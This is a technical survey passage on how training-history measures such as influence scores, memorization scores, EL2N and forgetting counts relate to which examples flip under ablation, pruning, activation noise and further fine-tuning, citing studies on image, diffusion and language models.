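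H, called the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and multiplying by its inverse moves the weights further in directions where the loss is flat. By the chain rule, the loss on z changes at the rate ∇L(z)ᵀ dθ/dε. Removing one of n training examples corresponds to ε = −1/n, which gives

increase in loss on z after removing i ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i).

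A positive value means example i helped the model with z. Some papers define the score with the opposite sign or leave out the 1/n, so the convention needs checking. Setting z = i gives an example's influence on itself, which is the gradient-based counterpart of the memorization score.

The calculation needs the finished weights and the training data, but no checkpoints. The hardest part to compute is the Hessian, which would have a billion rows and a billion columns for a model with a billion weights. Researchers approximate it instead, and Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes scaling these approximations to a model with 52 billion weights. A small share of the training data accounted for most of the influence on a typical output, but no single text had much effect.

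The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum and that the loss is bowl-shaped around it. Large networks often violate both assumptions. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate in small image classifiers but often wrong in ResNet-50, a much deeper network. For language models, it is also unclear what a high score means. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier tests on pretraining data did not check that the top-scoring texts had the relevant property. A text might score high for a question about a fact because it shares some other feature with the question.

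A cheaper method, TracIn, follows the gradients during training. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single update. If the model trains on example i with learning rate η, its weights change by −η∇L(i). To a first approximation, the loss on z then falls by

η ∇L(i) · ∇L(z).

Adding this up over saved checkpoints t gives

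TracIn(i, z) = Σ_t η_t ∇L(i, θ_t) · ∇L(z, θ_t).

When the two gradients point in similar directions, training on i reduces the loss on z. When z = i, each term is η_t times the squared length of the example's own gradient, so the measure is closely related to GraNd.

TracIn needs the checkpoints, the learning rate at each one and a gradient for every example at every checkpoint, but not the Hessian. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that this approximation assumes the model sees every example once between consecutive checkpoints, and that it gives outliers with very large gradients scores that are too high. The exact version assumes that the model trains on one example at a time with plain gradient descent, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because it would be far too slow.

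*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse et al., 2026) estimates each training example's influence with a form of steering. The method divides the training data into overlapping subsets, and the largest test used 1,000 subsets to cover about 11.4 million examples. For each subset, it learns a small adjustment, computed from a frozen model's activations, that improves predictions on that subset and leaves unrelated predictions nearly unchanged. Each adjustment is applied to a new input to measure the change in loss, and a regression on these changes estimates each training example's influence on that input. The method was more accurate on pretraining data than the strongest alternatives and over 12 times faster. The regression assumes that only a few examples matter to each prediction, which only partly fits Anthropic's finding that influence is concentrated but still spread widely. The study does not test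 whether influence predicts how an input responds to ordinary steering.

### What breaks in language models

Most language models train on most of their text only once, so there is no series of epochs to average over. The text often has no label either, so a researcher has to replace "correct" with another criterion, such as low loss on the text, recall of a fact or word-for-word continuation.

Loss is the easiest to compute because the Pythia and OLMo checkpoints are public. The nearest equivalent of learning speed is the step at which an example's loss falls below some threshold and stays there. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) uses a similar measure. It groups the training data in each domain by the step at which the model memorized it, which varied widely between texts.

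A weakness of a fixed threshold is that a standard license notice may pass it early because the model has seen many similar notices, while a page of names and numbers may never pass it. If the order of the training data is public, a researcher can instead compare the loss on a text just before and just after the model trained on it. This change is a closer measure of what the model learned from that text, though it also includes the effect of any other training in the interval.

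A stricter test prompts the model with the first k tokens of a training text and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the next l tokens exactly. A single wrong token counts as failure, so *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) instead counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that separate the model's continuation from the real one. The paper uses 32 tokens of context and 64 of continuation, and follows texts that Pythia-1B and Amber-7B were trained on only once.

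Recall of these texts rose and fell from checkpoint to checkpoint, with no overall trend. The model later reproduced some texts it seemed to have forgotten, without training on them again. Adding random noise to the weights could also restore recall. A text that a model fails to reproduce at one checkpoint may therefore still be stored in its weights. A count of forgetting events based on exact continuation would include many of these fluctuations and would rise with the number of checkpoints tested.

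A researcher can count how often the training data state a fact. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained 12 models with up to 1 billion weights on English Wikipedia and saved about 4,000 checkpoints. It also marked which people, places and other entities each passage mentions, including indirect mentions such as "the team". A fact's frequency is the number of passages that mention both its subject and its answer. This count tracked model accuracy better than the number of visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, a common substitute.

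However, frequency is a poor measure of stability. Between checkpoints 20,000 steps apart, the 1-billion-weight model learned and forgot more of the frequent facts than of the rare ones. It may have forgotten more of them partly because it had learned more of them, since a model can forget only what it has learned.

In the same study, Gottesman and colleagues counted how often the model's answer to a question switched between correct and incorrect across six checkpoints. They then put a false statement before the question, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and checked whether the finished model repeated it. Facts with more switches during training were easier to override. This is close to testing which answers are fragile, but the false statement changes the input and leaves the weights and the way activations are computed unchanged. The analysis also left out facts with no switches,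 so it doesn't cover the most stable ones.

A simple option before fine-tuning is to compute each new example's loss under the base model (the pretrained model), which takes one pass through the data. The loss measures how unexpected the example is at that point, although the pretraining data may have included the same text. *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work by Leemann and colleagues, who tried several ways to predict memorization from a separate reference model and found that loss worked best.

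Dentan and colleagues wanted a prediction from the fine-tuning run itself, before it finished. They paused training once the median loss had fallen by 95%. By then, the model could classify the easy examples but had not yet memorized the ones it would later memorize. For each example, they took the activations h at the last layer and measured how well these fitted the label y:

PSMI(h, y) = average over random directions u of log [p(u·h, y) / (p(u·h) p(y))].

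The fraction compares how often the label and the projected activation occur together to how often they would if they were unrelated. A score of zero or less means the activations give no support for the label, so the model will probably have to memorize it. To check the predictions, the researchers trained 100 more models on different parts of the data. They counted an example as memorized if the finished model's behavior made it at least 55 times more likely to have been in the training set than not.

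The method worked well for three language models with 7 billion weights on three multiple-choice and classification datasets, though loss alone, measured at the same point in training, could do better with a carefully chosen threshold. An earlier method by Biderman and colleagues, designed for pretraining, rarely flagged a text wrongly but missed many that the finished model memorized. The newer method seems practical for fine-tuning on labeled data, but it does not solve the problem of predicting memorization in pretraining.

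### Accuracy before memorization

Fine-tuning on math problems often takes several epochs, so it provides some of the per-example training history that pretraining lacks. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, used this history to distinguish solving a problem from copying its solution. A model can reach the right final answer in many ways, but the training data contain only one written solution for each problem. If the model gives that exact solution a very high probability, it has probably memorized the solution.

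They measure this with perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token on the written solution. An example counts as memorized when its perplexity is at or below a threshold q. Let a_e be the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct after epoch e. The pre-memorization accuracy after m epochs is

min(the highest a_e among epochs up to m with perplexity above q, a_m).

If no epoch qualifies, the first term is zero. Suppose accuracy on a problem is 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.0 over four epochs, and the model has memorized the solution by the third. The pre-memorization accuracy is then 0.6. Another problem with accuracies of 0, 0, 1.0 and 1.0, memorized at the same point, would get 0, even though the finished model answers both correctly every time. The measure requires sampling several answers to every training problem after every epoch, which takes much more compute than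 logging the loss.

Averaged over the training set, this number closely matched accuracy on new problems. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH, varying the learning rate, number of epochs and amount of data. Across these runs, the average explained 88% to 97% of the variation in test accuracy. They chose q to give the best match, which improves the result, but a value chosen on one to three runs also worked on other runs. Because the comparison is between training runs, it does not show that the measure distinguishes individual problems.

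A second experiment does compare individual problems. The researchers made the fine-tuned models begin their solutions with "First" or "We know that", which the written solutions did not start with. A model that can solve the problem should still reach the answer another way. Accuracy on the training problems was nearly perfect without these openings, but adding them reduced it much more on problems with low pre-memorization accuracy than on those with high pre-memorization accuracy.

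This is the clearest evidence in a language model that training history distinguishes training examples that look equally well learned at the end of training. However, the experiment changed only the prompt. An ablation or a steering vector might also stop a model from reproducing a memorized solution, but the experiment does not show that the model would fail on the same problems. It also did not test whether the trained model's uncertainty over the first few words would have predicted the failures just as well.

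### How far the measures overlap

Many of these measures rise and fall with plain difficulty. Learning speed and confidence are both averages over epochs of how well the model does on one example. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, write them as a single formula,

(1/T) Σ_t φ(model at epoch t, example),

where φ can be correctness, the probability of the true label or a similar quantity. They note that Zhao and Triantafillou found a strong rank correlation between such averages and memorization scores.

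The correlation makes sense given how the memorization score behaves in practice. Image classifiers usually fit nearly all their training data, so the first probability in the formula is close to 1. The score is then roughly 1 minus the accuracy of models that never saw the example, which is an ordinary measure of its difficulty. EL2N also measures error directly. Paul and colleagues show in a simplified case that an example has a lower average GraNd score if the model learns it quickly and retains it, and a higher score if the model forgets it many times.

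These measures overlap only partly. The forgetting study found a rank correlation of 0.56 between the time an example was first learned and its number of forgetting events. Examples can also be equally hard for different reasons, such as being mislabeled, being rare but valid, or lying close to the boundary between two classes. An intervention might affect these examples differently, but a single difficulty score would not distinguish them. A correlation between any of these measures and flips may also reflect only the small margins of hard examples, so a fair test has to control for difficulty.

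### Planting examples with high scores

Do and colleagues showed that someone who supplies training data can deliberately raise its memorization scores. They were motivated by data markets, where a buyer might pay more for examples that affect a model more. The most effective attack replaced an image with its pseudoinverse, a matrix operation's output that looks like a structured pattern, and kept the original label. The attack needs access only to a model's outputs, not its weights, and requires no knowledge of the distribution that the rest of the data came from.

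With ten altered images in the training set of a VGG-11 classifier, the average memorization score rose by 0.62 on handwritten digits, where unaltered images averaged 0.01, and by 0.43 from 0.23 on CIFAR-10. Test accuracy did not fall significantly, so checking accuracy would not reveal the change. With 1,000 altered images, the scores rose by only 0.20 and 0.09, perhaps because the model could learn the altered images from one another. The attack also raised substitutes for the score that take less compute, including one based on confidence during training.

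The scores are accurate for these images, since a model does have to memorize them. But a tester who used the scores to choose which inputs to recheck after an intervention could waste much of their effort on planted images that no user would submit.

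## Ablation and pruning: which examples fail when parts of a network are removed

Researchers have compared fragility with training history most directly in small image classifiers, by removing neurons until the classifier's answer changes. The results are clearer for mislabeled images than for unusual examples with correct labels, or for pruning, which removes weights without targeting a particular example.

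### Counting the neurons behind one answer

Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels to a random wrong class. A model can learn a random wrong label only by memorizing it. The researchers then took 1,000 correctly labeled and 1,000 mislabeled training images and counted how many neurons they had to remove before the model's answer to each one changed. For each image, the search works as follows:

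1. Add random noise to the image five times and average the model's predictions, so that the search does not exploit quirks of the exact pixels.
2. Take the loss on this image minus the average loss on a random batch of training images, and compute its gradient for every neuron.
3. Set the output of the neuron with the largest gradient to zero. In a convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the image, remove the whole output of one filter (a channel).
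4. Repeat until the model's answer changes.

Subtracting the batch loss in step 2 favors neurons that matter for this image but little for others. The search is greedy, meaning it picks the neuron that looks best at each step and never undoes a choice, so a smaller set might also work. Maini and colleagues averaged each image's count over 30 training runs.

Predictions on mislabeled images flipped after an average of 5.1 neurons were removed, compared with 15.7 for correctly labeled images. More than 90% of the mislabeled images needed fewer than ten removals. These removals also did less harm to accuracy on the rest of the training set, which was about 10% higher than after the removals for correctly labeled images.

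Removing five well-chosen neurons from different layers could flip a model's answer, but changing a whole layer often had less effect. In one test, the researchers replaced a single layer's final weights with its weights from an earlier checkpoint. The models learned most of the wrong labels only after epoch 30, but they usually still gave those labels when one layer's weights came from before then. In another test, the researchers reset one layer and retrained it on correctly labeled images only. For most layers, the model still gave nearly all of the wrong labels, although the new weights were never trained on the mislabeled images.

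### Fragility as a detector of wrong labels

Maini and colleagues also used the neuron count to find mislabeled images, by flagging those that flipped after few removals. They measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that the method ranks a random mislabeled image as more suspicious than a random correctly labeled one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The neuron count scored 0.89, compared with 0.87 for learning time and 0.93 for forgetting time, two measures from earlier work.

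Fragility and training history therefore identify much the same images. Learning time is the better evidence for this because it comes from the original training alone. Forgetting time, unlike a count of forgetting events, measures how soon a model gets an example wrong once further training leaves that example out, so it already measures fragility under fine-tuning.

But two measures can find the same group without agreeing on the order of the examples inside it. Suppose that the neuron count and learning time are both normally distributed, with the same spread among mislabeled and correctly labeled images, and that they are unrelated within each group. Let p be the share of mislabeled images and let d₁ and d₂ be the gaps between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The correlation across all images is then

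p(1−p)d₁d₂ / √((1 + p(1−p)d₁²)(1 + p(1−p)d₂²)).

AUCs of 0.89 and 0.87 correspond to gaps of about 1.73 and 1.59 standard deviations between mislabeled and correctly labeled images. If 10% of labels are wrong and the two measures are uncorrelated within each group, these gaps produce an overall correlation of 0.20. The real correlation may be much higher, but it can't be determined from the detection scores. Predicting flips in an ordinary dataset requires knowing whether the measures agree among the correctly labeled images.

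Mislabeled images are also a special case, because what the model learned from other images favors the true class, and removing a few neurons may restore that prediction. An unusual photo with the right label may have no such competing class. Maini and colleagues studied unusual, correctly labeled images only with the tests on whole layers. For most of those images, too, no single layer was essential.

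### Confining memorization to chosen neurons

The same researchers then used a training method called example-tied dropout to decide in advance where memorization would go. The method keeps a fixed share of each layer's neurons active at all times and assigns each training example a few of the remaining neurons, which are active only when the model trains on that example. After training, the researchers switch off all the example-specific neurons at once. The table shows ResNet-9's accuracy before and after this step, with 10% wrong labels in the training data. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

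| Dataset | Training images, correct label (%) | Training images, wrong label (%) | Test images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 99.2 | 100 → 0.1 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.9 → 95.8 | 99.6 → 1.4 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

This ablation did not target any single example, but it removed nearly all of the wrong labels and slightly improved accuracy on new images. It also flipped about 9% of the correctly labeled CIFAR-10 training images. Most of these were ambiguous, unusual or mislabeled in the original dataset, as we would expect if memorized examples are more fragile. However, the training method created the separation between neurons that hold memorized examples and the rest. In ordinary networks, no one knows beforehand which neurons hold the memorized examples, or whether those neurons do anything else.

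### Small sets of neurons and random removal

A low neuron count does not mean that an example will fail first under a general ablation. If a random half of a network's neurons are removed, an example with five critical neurons has about a 3% chance of losing all five. Random removal will mostly flip answers through the combined damage to many neurons, and the search does not measure how well an example withstands that damage.

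A diffusion model generates an image by removing random noise step by step, guided by a text prompt. For some prompts, it reproduces a training image. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched for the neurons responsible for this copying in Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 500 memorized prompts. They first switched off neurons with unusually strong activations on a prompt until the copying stopped. They then switched the neurons back on one at a time and kept off only those whose return restored the copying.

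For prompts that produced exact copies, the median was 4 neurons, and for 28 prompts a single neuron was enough. Removing these neurons reduced the typical similarity between the output and the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, where 1 means identical. Removing the same number of random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.80.

Other memorized prompts depended on many more neurons. For prompts that reproduce the layout of a training image with varying details, the median was 21 neurons, and about a third involved 50 or more. Strong memorization does not guarantee that removing a few neurons will flip the output, even with a search designed to find the right ones.

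Some neurons are tied to more than one memorized example. Two neurons in Stable Diffusion accounted for 17% of the exact copies, one linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located* (2024) similarly reports that searches based on different sets of memorized prompts find largely the same neurons. Removing a few such neurons would flip a group of related inputs together, and a training measure calculated separately for each example would not show which inputs belong to the same group.

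Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Dori*, dispute that the memory is in those neurons. After pruning, the original prompts seldom reproduced their images, but small changes to the numerical form of the prompts brought nearly all of them back. The same procedure did not make the model reproduce images it had not memorized. Different pruning methods also selected different weights for the same image. Pruning had apparently stopped one prompt from producing the image without removing the image from the model. A neuron count may therefore describe a particular input better than the training example behind it.

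### Memorized answers that outlast correct ones

In some small language models, memorized answers are more robust than others. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained transformers (the design behind most language models) on two artificial tasks, with wrong answers in 5% of the training data. The tasks were adding four-digit numbers and answering questions that require combining two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?"

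In the addition task, the model first gave the correct sums even for problems with wrong training labels, reaching about 100% accuracy by step 4,000. It began to memorize the wrong labels only after step 5,000. By the usual measures, the wrong labels were learned late and should be fragile.

Du and colleagues then disabled important attention heads by making each position in the text attend only to itself. In the two-fact task, this damaged correct answers to new questions more than memorized wrong answers. The model needed every reasoning step to reach a correct answer, but it had linked each memorized answer to several parts of the question and to intermediate results, so it could still recall the answer when one of these was lost. In the addition task, disabling the heads that read the leading digits mainly hurt correct addition, while disabling those that read the second digits mainly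 hurt the memorized answers.

The opposite happened when the researchers took activations from the checkpoint at step 1,000, before memorization, and inserted them into the upper layers of the finished addition model. Support for the memorized answers fell sharply, and accuracy on new problems returned to 100%. Late learning thus predicted which answers would fail when the intervention undid what the model had learned late, but not when it removed a part that the general method depended on. The models are small and were trained on artificial data, but the results are enough to rule out a general law that memorized answers break first under ablation.

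### Comparing groups of pruned and unpruned models

In pruning studies, researchers usually remove a large share of a network's weights by a general rule, such as cutting the smallest ones. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for images that such pruning affects consistently. They trained 30 unpruned models and 30 models at each level of pruning. A test image is a pruning-identified exemplar if the most common answer among the models at a given pruning level differs from the most common answer among the unpruned models, whether or not the unpruned models' answer is correct.

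On ImageNet, pruning 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy from 76.7% to 72.6% and produced 5,136 such exemplars, about 10% of the test set. The unpruned model correctly classified only 39.8% of a sample of them. Among 1,230 images that 85 people examined, 20% of the exemplars had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the other images. About 44% of the exemplars required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others.

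At lower levels of pruning, chance may account for many of the exemplars. Hooker and colleagues counted 1,819 with 30% of the weights removed and 2,193 with 50% removed. They also counted 2,019 in a group of models whose weights were only rounded to 16 bits, which barely changed accuracy. Since each group came from separate training runs, most of those 2,019 images probably had close votes that would have changed between any two groups of 30 models. Images with close votes are hard almost by definition, so the low accuracy on exemplars does not by itself show that pruning disproportionately affects hard images. The count at 90% pruning is far enough above 2,000 to reflect pruning itself.

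### Early error and disagreement in text models

In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) repeated this approach with text and added a training measure. They applied eight pruning methods to BERT and a BiLSTM on four datasets. With five pruning levels and 30 initializations per setting, they trained 9,840 models. The table shows the share of SNLI test examples on which the pruned and unpruned groups of models disagreed. In SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Both methods in the table prune in rounds and retrain after each. One removes the weights with the least estimated effect on the loss, and the other removes random weights.

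| Model | Choice of weights | 20% pruned | 50% | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Least effect | 3% | 5% | 8% | 13% | 28% |
| BERT | Random | 4% | 11% | 17% | 66% | 66% |
| BiLSTM | Least effect | 6% | 5% | 5% | 6% | 23% |
| BiLSTM | Random | 6% | 5% | 5% | 16% | 46% |

The BiLSTM's disagreement rate stays near 5% over a wide range of pruning levels. If removing weights caused those disagreements, they should increase as more weights are removed, so they may come from chance or from the retraining. BERT's 66% disagreement under random pruning has a different explanation. SNLI has three classes of roughly equal size, so a model so damaged that it always gives the same answer would disagree with a good one about two-thirds of the time. Flips at that level of pruning depend on which class an example belongs to and have little to do with its training history.

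Tropeano and colleagues sorted the training examples into 20 groups by EL2N, the measure of early error, calculated about a third of the way through training. Disagreements were concentrated in the groups with the highest scores. With the least-effect method, disagreements made up as much as 80% to 100% of those groups for BERT and up to 70% for the BiLSTM. This is the most direct evidence that a training measure predicts disagreement after pruning in a pretrained language model, though BERT is small and was only used to classify text.

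The evidence supports the claim that pruned and unpruned models tend to disagree on examples with large errors early in training (high EL2N scores). The paper calls these examples "influential" and concludes that pruning does most harm to the examples that matter most for learning, but a large early error does not establish how much training on an example affected the model's answers to others. The affected texts looked only slightly harder to read. On SNLI, they scored at most about 3% worse on average on standard readability formulas.

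### Retraining after pruning

In both of these studies, the pruned models were trained differently from the unpruned ones, so a changed answer could come from the training rather than the missing weights. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) separated these two causes in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*. Their pruning method repeatedly removes a fifth of the remaining weights and retrains the model. They grouped training images by EL2N and compared each group's average loss in the pruned and unpruned models.

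Pruning changed the loss of high-EL2N images most. At the pruning level with the best accuracy, the loss of the top 20% changed on average 3.5 to 71 times as much as that of the other 80%, depending on the dataset and model. The loss of these hard and atypical images fell, so the pruned model fitted them better. It rose only under heavier pruning, in two models trained on CIFAR-10.

Jin and colleagues then ran the same retraining schedule without removing any weights. For VGG-16, an image classifier, this gave the same test accuracy on CIFAR-10 as pruning, until pruning left fewer than 1% of the weights. Longer training also reduced the training loss similarly. Most of the benefit on hard images therefore seems to come from the extra training.

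When some training labels were wrong, removing weights itself left the network unable to fit all the training data, and the mislabeled images were the first it failed to fit. With 15% to 60% random labels, the unpruned VGG-16's loss was only 0.03 to 0.13 higher on the mislabeled images than on the others. In the pruned models with the best test accuracy, it was 1.38 to 2.97 higher.

EL2N therefore predicts the size of the change in an example's loss after pruning and retraining, but whether the loss rises or falls depends on the amount of pruning and on whether the label is correct. This is another reason to count the examples that improve separately from those that get worse.

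### Weight directions that few examples use

Another kind of edit avoids the problem of retraining and suggests why memorized material can be easy to remove. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) ranks the directions in which a model's weights could move by how sharply the loss curves along them. For a single memorized example, the loss curves sharply in some directions because a small change to the weights spoils the exact match, but these directions differ from one example to the next. Averaged over the data, the loss therefore looks flat in directions used for memorization and more sharply curved in directions that many examples share. Suppose that moving the weights in one direction affects only one example in 1,000, with a curvature of 50, and that moving them in another affects all 1,000, each with a curvature of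 1. The average curvature is 0.05 in the first direction and 1 in the second.

The method estimates this average for a weight matrix W from two quantities. A is the average of aaᵀ, where a is the list of activations entering the matrix. G is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss at its output. If A has principal directions vⱼ with sizes μⱼ, and G has principal directions uᵢ with sizes λᵢ, the matrix can be written as

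W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ,

and the estimated curvature of each component is λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and sets the rest to zero. Merullo and colleagues applied it to three layers of OLMo-2 7B.

The edit reduced the share of memorized training passages that the model reproduced word for word from 99.9% to 3.4%. For a separate set of famous historical quotations, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A competing method, which uses a list of memorized passages to learn what to remove, lowered the rate for the quotations only to 60%. The curvature edit needs no such list, although the researchers did use memorized text to choose which layers to edit. The edit also did some general damage, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 19.0 to 22.8. The next table shows how much of its original performance the model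 kept on different kinds of task.

| Task | Performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions about facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reproducing memorized text | 3–16% |

The edited model did worse at arithmetic even when its reasoning stayed intact. In one word problem, it wrote exactly the same steps as the original model but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorized individual sums, or it may calculate them with directions it rarely uses for other text.

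The same edit corrected wrong labels but removed rare facts, so its effect on wrong labels is a poor guide to its effect on rare facts. Merullo and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, an image classifier, with 10% wrong labels. Before the edit, the model gave 81.6% of the mislabeled training images their wrong label and 10.5% their true class. After the edit, those shares were 3.5% and 66.5%. In OLMo-2, the edit barely changed answers about common relations, such as a country's largest city, but accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78%. The ranking of relations by frequency is approximate and comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

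Common facts were therefore safer under this edit, whereas the model forgot more frequent facts than rare ones between Gottesman and colleagues' checkpoints. We can't tell from either comparison which individual facts will flip. Merullo and colleagues deliberately studied groups of data, and found that the more strongly a task's activations used the flat directions, the more that task suffered. Applying the same calculation to single inputs would be a natural test.

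### Noise in the activations

Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, come closer to a measure for single inputs. They add random noise to the activations throughout an image classifier, without changing the weights, and run each image up to 1,000 times. The "escape noise" is the smallest noise level σ at which the original answer appears in at most half of the runs. It measures how much noise is needed to flip an input, and adding this noise resembles steering in a random direction. Only low noise levels are informative, because with enough noise the answers no longer depend on the image.

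On ImageNet and CIFAR-100, predictions flipped at lower noise levels for images with high memorization scores. The researchers describe the correlation as strong, but they averaged over groups of images with similar scores, which can make a weak relationship look strong. If the correlation for single images were 0.3, averaging over groups of 100 could raise it to about 0.95. Adding noise to the images themselves produced a similar trend, so the result may mean only that highly memorized images lie close to the boundary between two classes.

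The kind of noise mattered more when Ren and colleagues compared whole models. As they increased the share of random labels in the training data, the average escape noise fell steadily when they added the noise to activations, but showed no consistent trend when they added it to weights. A model that has memorized more is therefore not always more fragile to internal disturbances.

Ren and colleagues also argue that escape noise measures more than confidence, because its average stayed nearly level during training while average confidence rose. But that comparison is between stages of training, and within one finished model, the images with the smallest margins could still be the first to flip.

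## Fine-tuning: which examples a model forgets when trained further

Fine-tuning usually makes a model forget some of what it had learned. The best-known finding is that the model first forgets the examples it learned last in its original training. There is strong evidence that this pattern holds on average, but the evidence is much less clear for individual examples.

### Learned last, forgotten first

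Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, trained ten ResNet-18 image classifiers on half of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs, then on the other half for another 100. The second stage included none of the old images, and accuracy on the old classes fell sharply. The networks still correctly classified most of the images they had learned early, but they misclassified many of those they had learned late as soon as the second stage began. The paper is an early version of *Predicting the Susceptibility of Examples to Catastrophic Forgetting*.

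A common way to reduce forgetting is replay, which mixes saved old examples into the new training. Hacohen and Tuytelaars repeated the experiment with 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 saved images. With more replay, the networks kept most of the images they had kept with less, plus others they had learned more slowly. Less replay works like a higher dose of fine-tuning, so images learned faster tended to survive higher doses.

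The researchers also used this pattern to choose which images to save. Compared with saving images at random, leaving out the fastest- and slowest-learned images raised final accuracy by 1.0 to 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.4 to 2.5 points on CIFAR-100, although the CIFAR-100 gains were within the standard errors. The best mix of saved images stayed similar when the second task was recognizing rotations or memorizing random labels. This is indirect evidence that the pattern holds for different new tasks, since the same mix could work best even if the model forgot different images for each task.

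Hacohen and Tuytelaars counted a test image as remembered if a network classified it correctly at the end of both stages. They grouped images remembered by a similar share of the ten networks and averaged the learning speeds in each group. Across groups, the correlation between average learning speed and the share of networks that remembered the images was 0.995.

An image the network never learned also counts as not remembered. Such an image has a low learning speed almost by definition, so it strengthens the correlation even though the network had nothing to forget. Never-learned images probably can't explain the whole pattern, because it also appears in the training images, and a network like this usually fits nearly all of those.

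### Averages and single images

The grouping is a bigger problem for predicting individual flips. With ten networks, the share that remember an image can take only eleven values, so the correlation of 0.995 is calculated from at most eleven averages. A made-up example with twelve images shows how much this can matter.

| Networks that remember the image | Learning speeds of the four images | Average |
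|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.6 |

The three averages lie on a straight line, so their correlation with the number of networks is 1. Across the twelve individual images, the correlation is only 0.34. Two of the images have the same learning speed, 0.5, but two networks remember one and eight remember the other.

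When every image in a group has the same outcome, and each group counts in proportion to its size, the two correlations are related by

r(single images) = r(group averages) × (standard deviation of the group averages) / (standard deviation of all the images).

In the example, the standard deviations are 0.082 and 0.238, a ratio of 0.34. A correlation of 0.995 between group averages is therefore compatible with almost any positive correlation across single images. Hacohen and Tuytelaars don't report the single-image correlation or the spread within groups, which would show how strong that correlation is.

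Predicting what one network will forget is harder still, since rankings of images by how easily they lapse agree only partly between seeds.

### Slow learning for different reasons

Networks do not easily forget some of the images they learn late. Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, divided a training set into two random halves. They trained ResNet-9 on one half until it classified every image correctly, then continued training it on the other half. For each image in the first half, they recorded the epoch in the first stage from which the network always classified it correctly, and the epoch in the second stage, if any, from which it always misclassified it.

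They did this with three kinds of difficult image:

- **Mislabeled images.** With 10% wrong labels in CIFAR-10, the network learned many of the mislabeled images at the same time as correctly labeled ones, but forgot them much faster.
- **Rare images.** The researchers merged the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 larger ones, each with five subgroups of between 500 and 32 images. The network learned the smaller subgroups later, but subgroup size had little relation to how soon it forgot an image.
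- **Complex images.** In a mixture of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the network learned many correctly labeled photographs as late as the mislabeled images, but did not forget them as quickly.

Learning time alone would therefore have been a poor guide to forgetting among the correctly labeled images. This seems to conflict with Hacohen and Tuytelaars, but the two experiments used different kinds of new data. In the split-half experiment, the second half contained the same classes, so training on it still reinforced the right answers for difficult photographs and worked against only the wrong labels. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, training on the new classes reinforced none of the old answers, and the slowly learned ones may have had the smallest margins.

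The effect of wrong labels also appears in text. When the researchers fine-tuned BERT on one half of a set of film-review sentences and then on the other, the sentences it forgot soonest from the first half were mislabeled, such as "Lacks depth", which was labeled as positive.

### A weaker link in language models

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, looked for the same order in Llama 2 7B. They used 21 multiple-choice tasks, each reduced to two options per question. They fine-tuned the model on a task's correct answers, then on random answers, which should make it forget the skill, and then on the correct answers again. An example counted as forgotten when the model's confidence in the right answer fell to 0.6 or below, and as learned when it reached at least 0.6.

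In most of the tasks the researchers could plot, the examples that the model learned first tended to be the last it forgot, a weak but consistent link. The researchers measured the learning order while the model was relearning the task, after the forgetting had happened, so that order couldn't have been used to forecast the forgetting. The analysis left out examples that the model never learned or never forgot, so it doesn't cover the most stable ones.

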